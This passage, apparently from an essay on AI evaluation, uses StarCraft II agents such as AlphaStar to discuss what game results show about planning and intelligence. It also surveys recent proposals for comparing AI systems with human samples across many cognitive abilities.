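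AlphaStar's losses to unusual strategies support the same conclusion, but not decisively. People also plan worse in unfamiliar situations, and AlphaStar may have planned well in ordinary ones.

A researcher could test planning directly with a new building in a seven-minute mini-game. The building costs 500 minerals, produces nothing for three minutes and then yields 50 minerals every ten seconds. A player who buys it after one minute collects 18 payments, or 900 minerals, for a profit of 400. If the delay is five minutes, the player collects only six payments and loses 200. A player who plans should buy the building only in the first version.

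The agent would need to see the building's price, delay and yield in its observations, and to have trained on other combinations. If it bought the building whenever it had the money, it would have learned a habit. If it made the right choice for new combinations, including delays longer than any in training, that would be good evidence of planning in this task. People would see the same numbers on the screen, and the test might show that some of them also rely on habit.

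### What a StarCraft II comparison can support

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence*, treat general abilities, skill in one domain and usefulness in realistic settings as separate things that need separate evidence. A high score on a fixed set of tasks may be good evidence of skill in one domain, but not of the other two. StarCraft II results are mostly evidence of this kind. Here are some possible results, assuming that a study has enough players, games and training runs:

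| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with human-like view and speed ranks above 99% of ladder players | It plays StarCraft II better than most regular players under these conditions | It is more intelligent than they are |
| People reach a score in 30 hours and the agent needs two years | People, with what they already know, learn this task from less play | People learn every task faster |
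| The agent's win rate drops from 80% to 30% with human-like precision | Much of its success depends on precision | It has no good strategies |
| The agent keeps most of its skill on new maps | It didn't just memorise the old ones | It would do well in another strategy game |
| The agent loses most games to professionals | This agent, trained this way, is weaker than they are | AI can't master the game |

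Even the middle column takes a lot of work to establish. Korzekwa expected AlphaStar to be easy to analyze because a replay contains every command, but he couldn't cleanly separate useful actions from pointless ones. He expects other tasks to be even harder to analyze. Driving has no simple way to win or lose, and there is no clear measure of a good novel.

### Testing people and machines on many abilities

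Claims about general intelligence need tests of many abilities, and researchers have proposed several such tests since 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It adapts human ability tests in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both models are now out of date. They did well on knowledge and very poorly on storing long-term memories.

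A single percentage can hide this unevenness. A system that scores 50% in all ten areas has the same average as one that scores 100% in five areas and zero in the other five. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* therefore looks at how the score changes when uneven results count against a system. With a geometric mean, for example, the even system still gets 50% and the uneven one gets zero. The generality measure is based on a similar idea, but the coherence-based approach requires researchers to sort the tasks into areas first.

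In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning, memory and social cognition, instead of giving each system a single score. Each faculty would have several private tasks, and a large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Each system's profile would show the percentage of people it beats on each faculty. A system that scored above the median adult on nine faculties but far below on one would probably still fail at some ordinary jobs.

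A human sample representing all adults with at least a secondary education would be very different from the players on the StarCraft II ladder. Almost any adult chosen at random would lose to the ladder's regular players, so an agent that beats half of those players might beat 99% of adults.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) deals with this problem by adjusting results for who took the test. A "human average" depends on both how hard the questions are and who answered them, and those people are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students. The paper uses a language model to extrapolate from the known sample to the world population. This puts different tests on one scale, but the scale's accuracy depends on the model's guesses about people who never took the test.

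*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses written rules to rate how much a task demands on each of 18 scales. These ratings don't change when AI improves, so they could supply the difficulty levels that the generality measure needs. If a StarCraft II mini-game had similar ratings, researchers could include it in one test with mazes and logic puzzles, though it would also need a rating for how quickly and precisely players must act.

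Another approach is to compare how people and machines behave, as well as their scores. *CogGym* (2026) proposes giving AI models the experiments that cognitive scientists have already run on people. An AI that makes the same mistakes as people is a better model of human thinking than one that makes none, even though it scores lower.

Burnell and colleagues find few good tests of attention and learning, and StarCraft II could help fill this gap. A player whose two bases are attacked at once has to divide attention between them. A study could count how many units people and agents save as the attacks get closer together in time. The agents would need a camera that limits what they see, what they know about their own units, and where they can give orders.
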